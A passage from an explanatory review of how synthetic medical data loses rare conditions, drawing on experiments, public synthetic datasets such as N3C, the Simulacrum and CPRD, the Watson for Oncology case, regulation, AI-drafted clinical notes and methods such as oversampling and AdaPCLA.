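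He and colleagues also trained classifiers on either 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic X-rays and tested both on 500 real ones. They compared ranking scores (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers trained on synthetic images did worst on lung lesions, scoring 0.13 lower than those trained on real images. They scored 0.08 lower on fractures and on fluid around the lungs. More than half of the image generator's training X-rays showed such fluid, so rarity can't be the only reason for the lower scores.

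The results for rare findings are also imprecise. If 2% of the test X-rays showed a lung lesion, the score would depend largely on ten patients and have a standard error of about 0.09. The labels may also have introduced errors, because the generator produced X-rays without diagnoses and another program presumably had to add them. The paper does not state which generation these synthetic X-rays came from. If they came from a later one, a single round would do less damage than the scores suggest.

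Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones improved scores for some findings and worsened them for others, with no clear pattern. This is disappointing because the generator was trained on 5,534 real X-rays, so its images could in principle have added information missing from the 1,000.

### Real data, more data and filters

He and colleagues then tested whether real data, larger synthetic datasets or filters could slow the decline. For text, they used GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per round. The table gives perplexity and word counts at generation 4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower value means the model predicts real reports better. Perplexity was about 5.4 at the start. The word counts leave out very common words such as "the".

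| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 | 62 |
| All synthetic, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 |

Replacing a quarter of the synthetic reports with real ones prevented most of the rise in perplexity, which was 6.81 with 50% real reports and 6.21 with 75%. But using 25% real reports did not make the output more varied. It contained 43 different words, compared with 62 when there were no real reports and thousands in the original reports.

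The word-choice settings could explain this difference. A model with a perplexity of 8 has learned much of what real reports contain, but strict settings keep most of that out of the text it writes. A hospital that shared the output would share only those few dozen words.

The larger synthetic datasets made perplexity worse and the vocabulary slightly richer. The perplexity of 211.5 had a standard deviation of 209, so the difference in perplexity may not be reliable. Either way, more output from the same generator could not restore the words it had stopped using.

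The filter kept the 75% of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, but among real reports it favoured those most unlike the rest. Favouring unusual real reports should give rare cases a larger share of the training data, but keeping only typical synthetic reports could remove rare cases that the generator had reproduced correctly.

Real data also helped the image generator, but it preserved the patients' sex ratio better than their ages. With synthetic images alone, 69.5% of the generation-4 X-rays appeared to show men, while a half-real mixture kept the share at 52.6%, close to the original 53.2%. Without real data, the ages would have had to shift by 10.3 years on average to match the real ones, and with 75% real data the figure was still 7.6 years. Filtering a mixture with 25% real images improved its Fréchet distance by 40%, making it almost as good as that of an unfiltered mixture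 with 50% real images.

He et al. conclude that only combining filtering with real data maintained "diagnostic integrity". Their tests do not support such a strong claim. The team measured vocabulary, perplexity, image quality, age and sex, but did not count masses, nodules or fractures, or check whether a model could still detect them.

### Forty-eight strokes

In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one round of synthetic data and reported results separately for each disease. They used records of 5,831 people from a health study in rural Korea. Only 48 had had a stroke, a number close to the 40 dissections in the chest-pain file.

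They fitted two generators, CTGAN (an adversarial network for tables) and a variational autoencoder, to 20 facts about each person, such as age, sex and laboratory results. They then trained classifiers on real or synthetic records and tested them on real records held out from the training of both the generators and the classifiers. The table gives the classifiers' sensitivity.

| Disease | Real cases | Trained on real records | Trained on CTGAN records | Trained on autoencoder records |
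|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol or other blood fats | 437 | 0.4% | 19.7% | 2.6% |
| High blood pressure | 423 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 4.2% |
| Diabetes | 185 | 0.3% | 31.4% | 1.5% |
| Stroke | 48 | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |

Most of CTGAN's large apparent advantage over the real records comes from how readily each classifier flags a patient. A classifier normally flags someone only when it estimates a probability above 50%, and hardly anyone reaches that level when 0.8% of people have had a stroke. The ranking score, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.557 for stroke with real records, 0.604 with CTGAN and 0.564 with the autoencoder, so all three classifiers were only slightly better than guessing.

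The CTGAN classifier found more strokes by flagging many more people. Its 89.1% accuracy implies that it flagged about 600 of the 5,831 people to find ten of the 48 strokes. Flagging 600 people at random would find about five. For high blood pressure, it flagged about 750 people and found 67 cases. Flagging 750 at random would find about 55.

CTGAN's standard training method may explain why classifiers trained on its synthetic data flagged so many people. The method shows the networks rare categories more often than they occur in the real data, so the generator has more chances to learn what sets them apart. The method can also exaggerate those differences, which would make a classifier flag too many people.

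The autoencoder matched the correlations in the real data better, with a similarity of 0.794 compared with 0.667 for CTGAN. Choosing a generator by this score would have meant choosing the autoencoder, even though its classifier found no strokes. The autoencoder also made extreme laboratory values less extreme. Skewness, a measure of how far a distribution stretches to one side, fell from 7.70 to 1.65 for one liver enzyme. CTGAN usually preserved such extremes better, but its results varied more between training runs.

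Kim and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 18.1% to 22.7% for CTGAN's 20.4% sensitivity to stroke. That range reflects the variation between five random starts, but not the uncertainty from having only 48 strokes to detect. Finding ten of them is consistent with a true sensitivity from about 10% to 35%. Kim and colleagues also tested adding synthetic patients with each disease to the real records, which did not reliably improve detection either.

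### What 160 imaging studies leave out

The October 2026 review by Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found more favourable results for augmentation. They compared models within each study, keeping the task, test and type of model the same so that only the training data differed. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than those trained on real ones. When the task was to outline an organ or tumour, the overlap with the correct outline was 10.2% lower in the median comparison.

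Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped. The median improvement was 5.3% for sensitivity, 4.3% for accuracy and 4.0% for the ranking score, but only 1.2% for outlining. These are relative changes, so a 5.3% improvement would raise a sensitivity of 80% to about 84%.

These medians do not show whether detection of rare conditions improved. The reviewers matched results for the same class or subgroup where a study gave them, but did not sort the changes by how common each class was. If a study reported small gains for nine common diseases and a large loss for a rare one, its median would still be a gain.

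More than 80% of the studies lacked complete information on sample size and uncertainty, so the reviewers could not give precise results more weight. They judged 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias. Researchers may also be more likely to publish results when a generator improved a model.

The most favourable results come from experiments in which the disease already had its own class. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%, and the classifiers' performance on real patients stayed stable as the synthetic share rose. One task was to recognise acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rare form that can quickly cause fatal bleeding. But each classifier only had to separate two labelled groups, which is much easier than finding 40 patients among 100,000.

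Augmentation can also look good because the original model was weak. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports better performance at other hospitals after adding synthetic bone scans to a small dataset. The model trained on the 181 real scans alone had a ranking score of 0.436 in internal tests, which is worse than guessing, and between 0.487 and 0.626 at the other hospitals. The gain might be smaller for a hospital that already has a reasonably good model.

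### Which patients privacy puts at risk

Experiments on medical models trained with differential privacy also show uneven losses, although most test diagnostic models rather than synthetic data. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* reviews 74 studies. With an epsilon of about 1, models often failed to train or became much less accurate. With an epsilon of about 10, some remained accurate enough for clinical use, helped by earlier training on other data. Models for chest X-rays and CT scans lost less accuracy than those for tissue slides, skin images and speech recordings, mostly because the datasets for those last three were smaller or more varied, and data on a rare disease is often both.

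The patients who are easiest to expose often belong to disadvantaged groups. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* examined the 1% of records that an attacker could most easily recognise as training data. In a set of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this 1% than in the data as a whole. Black patients were 31% more common, and patients with cancer 18%.

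*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found that the smallest groups were the most exposed, in datasets that included a US survey of medical spending. This held even when developers had used methods meant to make models fairer. Synthetic data generators learn from real records too, so they may well expose the same people.

Few of these comparisons measure performance on a rare disease separately. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) scores medical imaging models, with and without privacy protection, on men, women and three age bands. The youngest band includes everyone under 40. A model could perform equally well in all five groups and still miss every patient with a rare disease.

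### Patients invented by language models

A language model can also generate fictional patients without being trained on a hospital's records. Medical schools use these patients for teaching, and researchers use them to test diagnostic tools. By default, the patients are often strikingly similar to one another.

In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4 to generate 250 UK patients each. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56, although more than half of the population of England and Wales is under 25 or at least 60. GPT-3.5's patients were 64.7% male, and the small GPT-4 model's were 92.8% male. The small GPT-4 model used only nine full names, and 186 of its 250 patients were called John.

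They estimated the ethnicity of GPT-3.5's patients from their names. White British patients made up 74.4% of the sample, the same share as in the census. But there were no Black or Asian patients, although Black and Asian people make up 12.7% of the population. Anyone who checked only the White British share would have thought the sample was representative.

The prompts gave no instructions about age, sex or ethnicity, so a more specific request might have produced more variety. The gaps would still affect a user who asked for patients without specifying these. In the study by Ban and colleagues, half of the patients with aortic dissection were at least 53, so a cohort with nobody over 56 would leave out many people at ages when dissection occurs.

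*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason in writing before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 short case descriptions for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 in all. The researchers compared the patients' race and sex with US disease statistics. In the median condition, o3-mini's share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high and its share of women was 27 points too low. DeepSeek-R1's share of Black patients was 31 points too high and its share of women was 23 points too low.

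At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and in 16 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study found errors this large in 12 conditions with GPT-4. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the newer models were clearly no improvement. Both newer models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

The models exaggerated whatever was typical of each disease. If a disease is more common in women, for example, they made nearly all the patients women, so men with that disease became rare. These errors differ from the loss of a small group because the models made some minorities too common. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included statements that a disease was more prevalent in some group, but never used actual rates. Docking and colleagues suggest that such reasoning may strengthen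 the stereotype.

These two studies examined who the patients were and did not check which rare diseases or unusual symptoms were missing. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that earlier studies with language models had not tried to represent a whole population of patients, and warns that random sampling of real patients can miss rare but critical conditions. *SynGP500* (2025) avoids that problem by basing synthetic notes on the curriculum for Australian general practitioners, so the list of conditions does not depend on what is typical in the model's output. Its creators have not yet tested whether the notes help a model recognise rare conditions.

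### Why the results differ

In most of these experiments, synthetic records were a poor substitute for real ones. The size of the loss varied, and the number of rounds explains much of the variation. The classifiers in He and colleagues' direct comparison lost up to 0.13 in ranking score, while R2GenGPT lost nine-tenths of its sensitivity over four rounds. A loss as large as R2GenGPT's is unlikely when a hospital shares one synthetic file, unless recipients use the file to train further generators.

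He et al. also excluded real records from their main four-round experiments, as Gerstgrasser et al. did in their replacement tests. Hospitals will continue to collect real test results, and doctors correct at least some of the text that models draft, so contamination may be slower in practice, as He et al. acknowledge. How much slower depends on how carefully doctors check the drafts, which the experiments did not measure.

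Augmentation usually does better than synthetic data alone, unsurprisingly, because it keeps the real records. It is less clear why the imaging review found modest gains while He and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Publication bias may explain some of the difference. It may also matter that many studies generated images for labelled diseases, whereas He and colleagues generated X-rays without specifying what they should show, so a rare finding would appear only by chance.

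The choice of score also matters. Kim and colleagues' zero for stroke was visible only because they reported each disease separately, whereas Pilgram and colleagues averaged over all patients. The study by He and colleagues listed individual findings in its main experiments but not in its tests of remedies, so the most useful comparison is missing.

Stroke, the rarest disease that Kim and colleagues tested, affected 0.8% of the people in their study, about 20 times the share of patients with dissection in the chest-pain file. A generator trained on the chest-pain file would have almost as many examples of dissection as their study had of stroke, but it would have to separate them from 17 times as many other patients.

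## What is known from synthetic data in medical use

Researchers can count rare cases before and after synthesis in an experiment, but few people can do this in everyday medical use, and how much they can find out depends on the use. Public bodies release synthetic patient records to researchers, and some of these files have published comparisons with the real data. Companies can train medical products on synthetic cases that outsiders usually don't see. Language models draft notes that go into patients' records, and later models may learn from those notes.

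### Covid-19 deaths without an address

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) pools health records from institutions across the United States. It used software from the Israeli company MDClone to make synthetic versions that it might share more widely than the real records. According to Foraker, Guo and colleagues (2021) in *The National COVID Cohort Collaborative*, the software makes a new file for each research question. It replaces any category that only a few patients share, such as a ZIP code, with the word "censored", and it leaves out extreme numbers.

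Thomas, Foraker and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstrating an approach for evaluating synthetic geospatial and temporal epidemiologic data utility*, compared a synthetic dataset with the real records of nearly 1.9 million Covid-19 tests.

| | Real file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,854,968 | 1,854,950 |
| ZIP codes with a test | 17,041 | 5,819 |
| ZIP codes with a positive test | 6,660 | 1,798 |
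| ZIP codes with a hospital admission | 3,132 | 1,515 |
| Deaths in hospital | 2,032 | 2,032 |
| ZIP codes with a death | 831 | 16 |

The national totals in the synthetic data are almost perfect, but two-thirds of the ZIP codes are missing. Nearly all of the missing ZIP codes had fewer than ten tests, and none had more than 16. US health agencies often withhold counts below ten, so losing the ZIP codes with fewer than ten tests is ordinary suppression.

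The missing ZIP codes alone don't explain why 815 ZIP codes lost all their deaths. The missing ones had about 2.9 tests each, or 32,500 in total, which would include about 36 deaths at the national rate. The synthetic file also has 44,337 records marked "censored", about 12,000 more than the missing ZIP codes can account for. The software probably also hid the ZIP codes of individual patients who stood out in well-tested areas, for example because they had died. Anyone who mapped the deaths without noticing the censored records could conclude that nobody had died in 5,803 of the 5,819 remaining ZIP codes.

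Foraker and colleagues found that the missing ZIP codes had a median population of 7,048, compared with 12,263 for the others, and that their residents were somewhat poorer and less likely to have health insurance. Patients from these places were also older, with a median age of 48.7 compared with 43.5. Many probably lived in rural areas, which the real data already under-represented.

In the ZIP codes that remained, the monthly counts were usually close to the real ones. Where the synthetic file showed between 6 and 49 positive tests in a month, its count was on average 0.6 too low, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Counts that should have been zero were sometimes too high, and larger counts tended to be too low, much as in the 2020 census.

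Thomas and colleagues also compared the national epidemic curves and found almost no significant differences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of their two statistical tests checks whether the average daily difference is zero, and two files whose totals differ by only 18 tests were very unlikely to fail it. They acknowledge that an equivalence test might have suited the question better.

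Leaving out extreme values probably made the average hospital stay more accurate in the synthetic data. One real patient's stay was recorded as about minus 44,000 days, which pulled the real average down to 6.5 days. Without that error, the real average would be about 8.4 days, close to the synthetic average of 8.3. But a rule that removes extreme values could also remove a patient who really did spend a year in hospital.

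In a second synthetic file, with about 230,000 patients who had tested positive, Foraker and colleagues counted 1,008 deaths, 11% fewer than the 1,133 in the real file. The number of patients with diabetes differed by only 13 out of nearly 32,000. Models that predicted hospital admission had almost the same ranking score with either file (0.812 and 0.814), but the researchers tested the synthetic-data model on synthetic patients, so the score does not show how well it would work on real ones.

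An MDClone employee co-authored both comparisons. When the comparisons came out, nobody had published an evaluation of how well the synthetic files protected privacy, so it was unclear how much the loss of detail had improved that protection.

### Cancer records in England

The Simulacrum is a synthetic version of England's national cancer records that anyone can download. Health Data Insight, a social enterprise that works with the National Health Service, makes it. According to its *Synthetic data generation method*, the team summarises the real records in tables, each based on groups of at least 50 patients, then draws the details of every synthetic patient from those tables. On the same page, Health Data Insight warns that records of rarer cancers may not look realistic.

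A minimum of 50 patients per group is strict. The 40 aortic dissection patients in the chest-pain file would be too few for a group of their own, so their details would have to come from a group with at least ten other patients. Even with 500 patients, splitting a cancer by sex and five age bands would leave an average of only 50 per group. The *Sample simulacrum underlying tables* show outsiders what such summaries look like, but they cover breast and lung cancer, which are both common.

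NHS England's *Characteristics of the Simulacrum and how it can be used* reports that the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset, has more men with ovarian cancer than the real data. NHS England tells researchers not to use it for epidemiology or clinical decisions. According to Health Data Insight's *Limitations*, the dataset's count of stage-four breast cancers is very accurate, but its count of patients with those cancers who received a particular drug and survived for more than 90 days is more approximate.

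Kafatos, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research*, also report from experience that synthetic results differ more from the real ones when more characteristics define a group, but they do not say by how much. Several of them work for Health Data Insight or for companies that use the Simulacrum. A formal evaluation of the Simulacrum's accuracy and privacy was still under way in 2025.

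These weaknesses matter less because researchers mostly use the file to prepare an analysis that staff then run on the real records. Kafatos and colleagues reviewed 18 such projects for the drug company Amgen and found that 12 needed only one session on the real data. One project, on Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, produced its final results in about five weeks. The code written with the synthetic Ewing patients only had to run correctly on the real records, so the synthetic patients did not need to be realistic.

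Staff still apply disclosure control to results from the real data. In final tables, they replace every count from one to five with an asterisk, and the lowest and highest values with the 5th and 95th percentiles. The smallest groups therefore disappear from these tables too, but the asterisks show where counts were removed.

Official advice on machine learning has changed. Public Health England's *Guide to using the Simulacrum and submitting code* (2020) ruled out using the Simulacrum for epidemiological questions but suggested it as a test dataset for machine learning. A model could pass such a test without being tested on a realistic record of a patient with a rare cancer. That guide has been out of use since 2022, and NHS England's later guide does not list testing models among the three main uses. Health Data Insight's *Protecting patient confidentiality* advises against sending regulators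 analyses based only on the Simulacrum without appropriate caveats.

NHS England also offers a cruder product, described in *Artificial data*. The method summarises each column separately and suppresses small numbers before generating any data. Suppression could remove a rare diagnosis. If the diagnosis remained, it would be assigned to patients regardless of age or sex, except where later processing corrected the most obvious mismatches.

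### Records from family doctors

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which the UK's medicines regulator co-sponsors, collects records from family doctors. It has released a synthetic file on heart disease risk with 499,344 patients and another on Covid-19 with 779,546. CPRD (2020) calls the heart disease file a proof of concept.

CPRD recommends its synthetic files for much more than the Simulacrum's makers recommend theirs. CPRD's *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* says that researchers can use them "instead of real patient data" for complex statistics and machine learning. The UK government's announcement with the same title calls such files valuable for developing and testing the algorithms in medical devices. A developer who followed this advice might never run the analysis on real records, the step that protects users of the Simulacrum.

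Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020), who developed CPRD's method, point out in *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software* that someone might still identify patients with rare diseases from summary statistics that would hide everyone else. They write that removing these patients is an option but can mean losing data that would help future patients.

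They chose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones that help predict it, partly because doctors can read the diagram and correct it. The network connected lupus, an uncommon autoimmune disease, to the steroids used to treat it, but it had no clear link between blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. A doctor would notice that gap at once and could add the arrow. Doctors can't use the diagram this way for a disease that has no variable of its own.

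Tucker and colleagues found no significant differences between real and synthetic data in any of the categorical variables. The synthetic data could still underrepresent uncommon conditions, because only a large shortfall would be statistically significant. They also found no significant differences when they deleted every patient with missing information, although the deletion visibly changed the age distribution. They warn that patients whose information is missing for a reason may be rare but important.

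Researchers have since used both CPRD files to study bias. *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data using synthetic data* tests its method on them, on the grounds that they closely resemble real records. Although such a study can find a bias that the generator copied, it cannot find one against patients the generator left out.

The clearest figures for rare diagnoses come from *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, which compared disease frequencies in real and synthetic data. The correlation was 0.989, but the typical relative error, calculated so that large errors count most, was 65%. Errors rose sharply for diagnoses with a prevalence below 0.05, presumably 5% of patients. Excluding those diagnoses raised the correlation to 0.994 and cut the typical error to 46%. The study suggests a lower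 cut-off of 0.013 to avoid excluding too many conditions. Either cut-off would improve the file's scores by removing diseases that the generator got wrong.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is the best-known medical product trained on invented patients. In July 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported, based on internal IBM documents, that the system had been trained on a small number of "synthetic" cases and had given unsafe and incorrect advice. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital that trained the system, told STAT it believed this was a test and not advice about a real patient.

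Doctors at the hospital wrote those cases, so Watson shows the risk of training on cases that do not represent the patients a system will be used for. It does not show a generator dropping or blurring rare records. A doctor who invents a lung cancer patient to illustrate the usual treatment has no particular reason to add severe bleeding, and a system trained on many such patients might never learn when that treatment is dangerous. STAT's report does not establish that this caused the bad advice.

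Doctors who write cases themselves can include any rare, dangerous combination they think of, as often as they like, whereas a generator fitted to records depends on how often the combination occurred in those records.

### What regulators ask

European law does not define synthetic data, and there is no standard measure of their quality, according to *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (Jiang, Domingues and Mendes, 2025). EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. A synthetic file counts as anonymous if no one could reasonably re-identify a person from it, but countries set that threshold differently. The risk of re-identification is highest for small populations and rare diseases, so a data holder who wants the whole file to count as anonymous has a reason to remove those patients.

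The EU's AI Act will require the training data of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be relevant and sufficiently representative. As passed in 2024, it lets developers use sensitive personal data to look for bias only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be good enough. This protects privacy, but a developer who checks for bias with synthetic data may miss a group that was lost when the data was generated.

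In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of AI devices to describe their data and report how well each device works for relevant subgroups. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 devices the agency authorised between 2015 and 2020 and found that only 17 of the public summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Even complete results by age, sex and race would not show that a device misses aortic dissections.

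The number of authorised devices trained partly on synthetic data is not publicly known. A device's public summary does not have to state where the training data came from, so counting the summaries that mention synthetic data would give only a minimum.

Koul and colleagues want developers to disclose the algorithm, settings and source code behind any synthetic data they use. They also suggest that the synthetic data should differ from the real data by no more than about 10%, that sensitivity in under-represented groups should fall by no more than 5%, and that the risk of re-identification should be no more than 1%.

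A synthetic chest-pain file with no dissections would easily meet the 10% limit, since it would differ from the real file by 0.04%. The sensitivity limit is the useful one, but with only 40 dissections, a drop of five percentage points would mean two more missed dissections, too few to distinguish from chance.

### AI-written notes

AI-written text is already common in hospitals. According to figures cited by He et al., 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. The share using it is probably higher now. Well-resourced health systems have adopted it most widely, and many use software that drafts notes from the audio of consultations.

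These figures count hospitals, not notes, so a hospital where one clinic is trying out the software counts the same as one where it drafts every discharge summary. They also don't measure how much of the text doctors correct, or how much of it has reached the training data of later models.

There is some direct evidence that notes drafted by language models omit important information. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations. The doctors found that 3.45% of the transcript sentences should have been covered in the notes but were not, and they judged about one in six of these omissions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Invented statements were less common, at 1.47% of the sentences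 in the notes. The average omission rate does not show whether the model was more likely to leave out unusual symptoms, which would make rare cases underrepresented in the records.

An omission can persist once it is in the record. He and colleagues imagine a patient with a small collapsed lung whose AI-drafted X-ray reports repeatedly state that there are no acute findings. The patient's later doctors read these reports, and a model trained on the reports learns that such an X-ray is normal.

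Doctors' corrections slow this process but don't stop it. Suppose a model leaves leg weakness out of 10% of the notes on dissection patients who have it, and doctors restore it in half of those. Then 5% of the notes still omit it. Restoring a missing symptom is harder than deleting a false one, because the doctor has to remember something the note doesn't mention.

Unlike the recipients of a synthetic file, a hospital can check a note against the patient's scans, laboratory results and prescriptions, which usually stay in the same record. If a scan showed a dissection and the discharge summary does not mention it, someone who compares the two can find the omission. If the summary omits a symptom that the patient only described aloud, there is nothing to compare it with unless the hospital keeps a recording of the conversation.

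### Whether anyone has been harmed

There is no documented case of a patient being harmed because a generator lost a rare kind of record. Warnings about this harm are based on experiments or on hypothetical patients, like the one with the collapsed lung. Koul and colleagues give another hypothetical example, in which a hospital adds synthetic records to sparse emergency data on Alaska Native patients, and a model trained on the combined data misjudges what care they need.

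One reason may be that synthetic records have had few chances to affect care. Most users of the Simulacrum never base a result on it. The N3C comparisons were a pilot to find out what the files were good for. If hardly any deployed models were trained mainly on synthetic patients, there would be little harm to find, however badly the generators reproduce rare diseases.

But if harm had occurred, it would be very hard to recognise. Doctors already misdiagnose about a third of aortic dissections, so one more missed case would not look unusual. To blame the synthetic data, an investigator would have to show that the doctor relied on the model, that the model missed the dissection because of its training data, and that the real records had contained similar patients whom the generator failed to reproduce. The last step requires confidential records that the model's developer may never have seen.

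The problem would also be hard to detect statistically. If a hospital network replaced a model that detects 80% of dissections with one that detects 60%, the new model would miss about 16 of the 40 dissections in 100,000 chest-pain visits, instead of eight. Even if the network knew about every dissection, that difference would be borderline statistically significant. A single emergency physician sees far too few dissections to notice the change.

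The hospital network would not learn of every aortic dissection. Some patients whom doctors send home die at home, and without an autopsy the death certificate may list a heart attack as the cause. The record then shows a coronary patient who was treated correctly but died, and the model appears to have been right. If the network later trains a new generator on these records, the patient counts as another case of acute coronary syndrome.

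Incident reports have a similar gap. They usually describe what happened to the patient and which device was in use, but the doctor who files one cannot know whether the device was trained on synthetic records unless its maker has disclosed it.

The absence of known cases sets no upper limit on how often synthetic training data leads to missed diagnoses. There is no count of how many missed diagnoses anyone has checked for a link to a model's training data, so such harm may be extremely rare, or nobody may have been in a position to see it.

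## Ways to keep rare cases, and what they cost

If a hospital network finds that its synthetic chest-pain file has lost the 40 aortic dissections, it can change the real records before fitting the generator, change how the generator learns, or change how it draws new records. Any of these can make dissections more common in the output, but making each synthetic case more accurate is harder and usually takes information from outside the 40 records.

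### Copying rare records

Oversampling means copying the rare records before fitting the generator. If each dissection record appears 100 times, dissections make up 3.8% of the training file instead of 0.04%. In tree-based synthesis, a split that isolates the dissection patients by their D-dimer would then reduce the squared error by about 23%, above the program's 1% threshold, instead of 0.3%.

The generator would then produce about 96 times as many dissections as it should. The network could easily correct this by keeping only one in 100 of them, or by telling users to give each a hundredth of the normal weight. A worse problem is that copying multiplies any peculiarity in these 40 people's records. If one of them has a mistyped blood pressure, the error appears 100 times. A rule that each leaf must hold at least five records also no longer guarantees five different people, because copies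 of one patient can fill the leaf.

SMOTE creates new records between two similar real ones. Given D-dimer values of 2,000 and 4,000, it might produce 3,100. This avoids exact duplicates, but SMOTE can't go beyond the range of the real cases. A record halfway between a patient with chest pain and one with weakness in one leg also may not resemble any real patient.

Oversampling and SMOTE take little computation, so they are a sensible benchmark for more elaborate methods. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which generators fitted to the same records improved a downstream model about as much as either method did, or at most modestly more.

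### A separate generator for the rare group

The network could instead fit one generator to the 40 dissection patients and another to the remaining 99,960, then merge their outputs in the right proportion. The number of dissections is then correct by design, and the other patients' data can't shift the dissection patients' D-dimer values toward those of the majority.

But the small generator has to learn everything from 40 people, including relationships that are much the same in all patients. With 50 numerical columns, it would have to estimate 1,225 correlations. Even if no two columns were related, about 61 of those correlations would look statistically significant by chance, and the generator would reproduce them as if they were features of the disease. When Andrey and colleagues fitted separate generators to groups of well over 10,000 people, the records became more realistic but were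 sometimes worse for training a classifier, so the method can fail to help even with plenty of data.

Yan and colleagues suggest a cruder version, removing rare diagnoses before fitting and restoring them afterwards. The result depends on how they are restored. If the network picked 40 synthetic patients at random and labelled them as dissections, the count would be right, but most of them would have a D-dimer of around 140.

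When the rare cases are extreme values of some measurement, it is possible to model only the tail. Gu and colleagues describe generators that fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above a threshold μ. Under this distribution, the share of those values that also exceed some higher value x is

(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. One such generator, ExGAN, can produce extreme rainfall of a requested severity without many real examples. For D-dimer, with a threshold of 3,000, a scale of 1,000 and a ξ of 0.5, about 5% of the values above the threshold would exceed 10,000. But if the network estimated ξ from 40 values, anything from about 0 to 1 would be plausible, and the share above 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. The method also does nothing for a dissection patient whose test results are all ordinary and who stands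 out only by their combination.

*SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) avoids fitting a model to the rare group. It extends Synthea, a simulator of patient histories, and lets the user create rare-disease patients who differ from patients with a common disease by a chosen amount. Because the tester knows which patients have the rare disease, the data is useful for testing whether an algorithm can find a small group. How closely the patients resemble real ones depends on the user's settings.

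### Changing how the generator learns

*AdaPCLA* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the training and leaves the records as they are. Its generator uses the diagnosis codes from a patient's earlier visits to predict which codes will appear at the next one. It calculates log-odds for each code, then converts them to a probability. A code with a frequency of 0.04% starts with log-odds of about −7.8, where the conversion curve is nearly flat, so small adjustments to the log-odds hardly change the predicted probability.

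AdaPCLA therefore adds a bonus to each code's log-odds during training:

bonus = log((1 − frequency of the code) ÷ frequency of the code)

The 0.04% code gets a bonus of 7.8, which raises its starting probability to 50%, where the curve is steepest. The program then gradually shrinks the bonus to zero during training, so the finished generator works without it.

Removing the bonus gradually matters. When Cui and colleagues kept the full bonus until the end of training and then dropped it all at once, they could no longer calculate two of the three scores for rare codes, presumably because the generator hardly produced any. A generator trained with 7.8 added to a code's log-odds learns log-odds of its own that are 7.8 too low.

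The method was tested on two versions of MIMIC, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The table compares the method with HALO, a similar generator without the bonus.

| | HALO, MIMIC-III | AdaPCLA, MIMIC-III | HALO, MIMIC-IV | AdaPCLA, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of codes in one visit that also occur together in the real training data | 82.6% | 79.8% | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| The same, for pairs with a rare code | 5.2% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
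| Accuracy on real patients of a classifier trained on the synthetic records | 87.6% | 90.4% | 85.9% | 91.3% |

The score for rare codes more than doubled on MIMIC-III, but about nine in ten of the pairs still never occurred in the training data. Some of these pairs are surely real combinations missing from the training data, so even a perfect generator would not score 100%. The classifier's accuracy is an average over 25 diagnoses and gives little information about the rarest codes.

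In another, less encouraging test, Cui and colleagues took 100 patient histories and tracked how the probabilities of selected codes changed as the bonus shrank. Rare codes that fitted the patient's history typically became 2.9 times as likely, but unrelated rare codes became 2.7 times as likely. In a test with 30 histories, the unrelated codes gained more. Much of the effect therefore seems to be that rare codes become more common in all patients, which corrects how often the codes appear more than whether they appear in the right histories.

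"Rare" here also means infrequent in the database. One of the paper's examples of a rare code is long-term use of blood thinners, which is not rare in general. Cui and colleagues did not test privacy, so it is unknown whether the method makes patients with rare codes easier to recognise.

### Asking for particular patients

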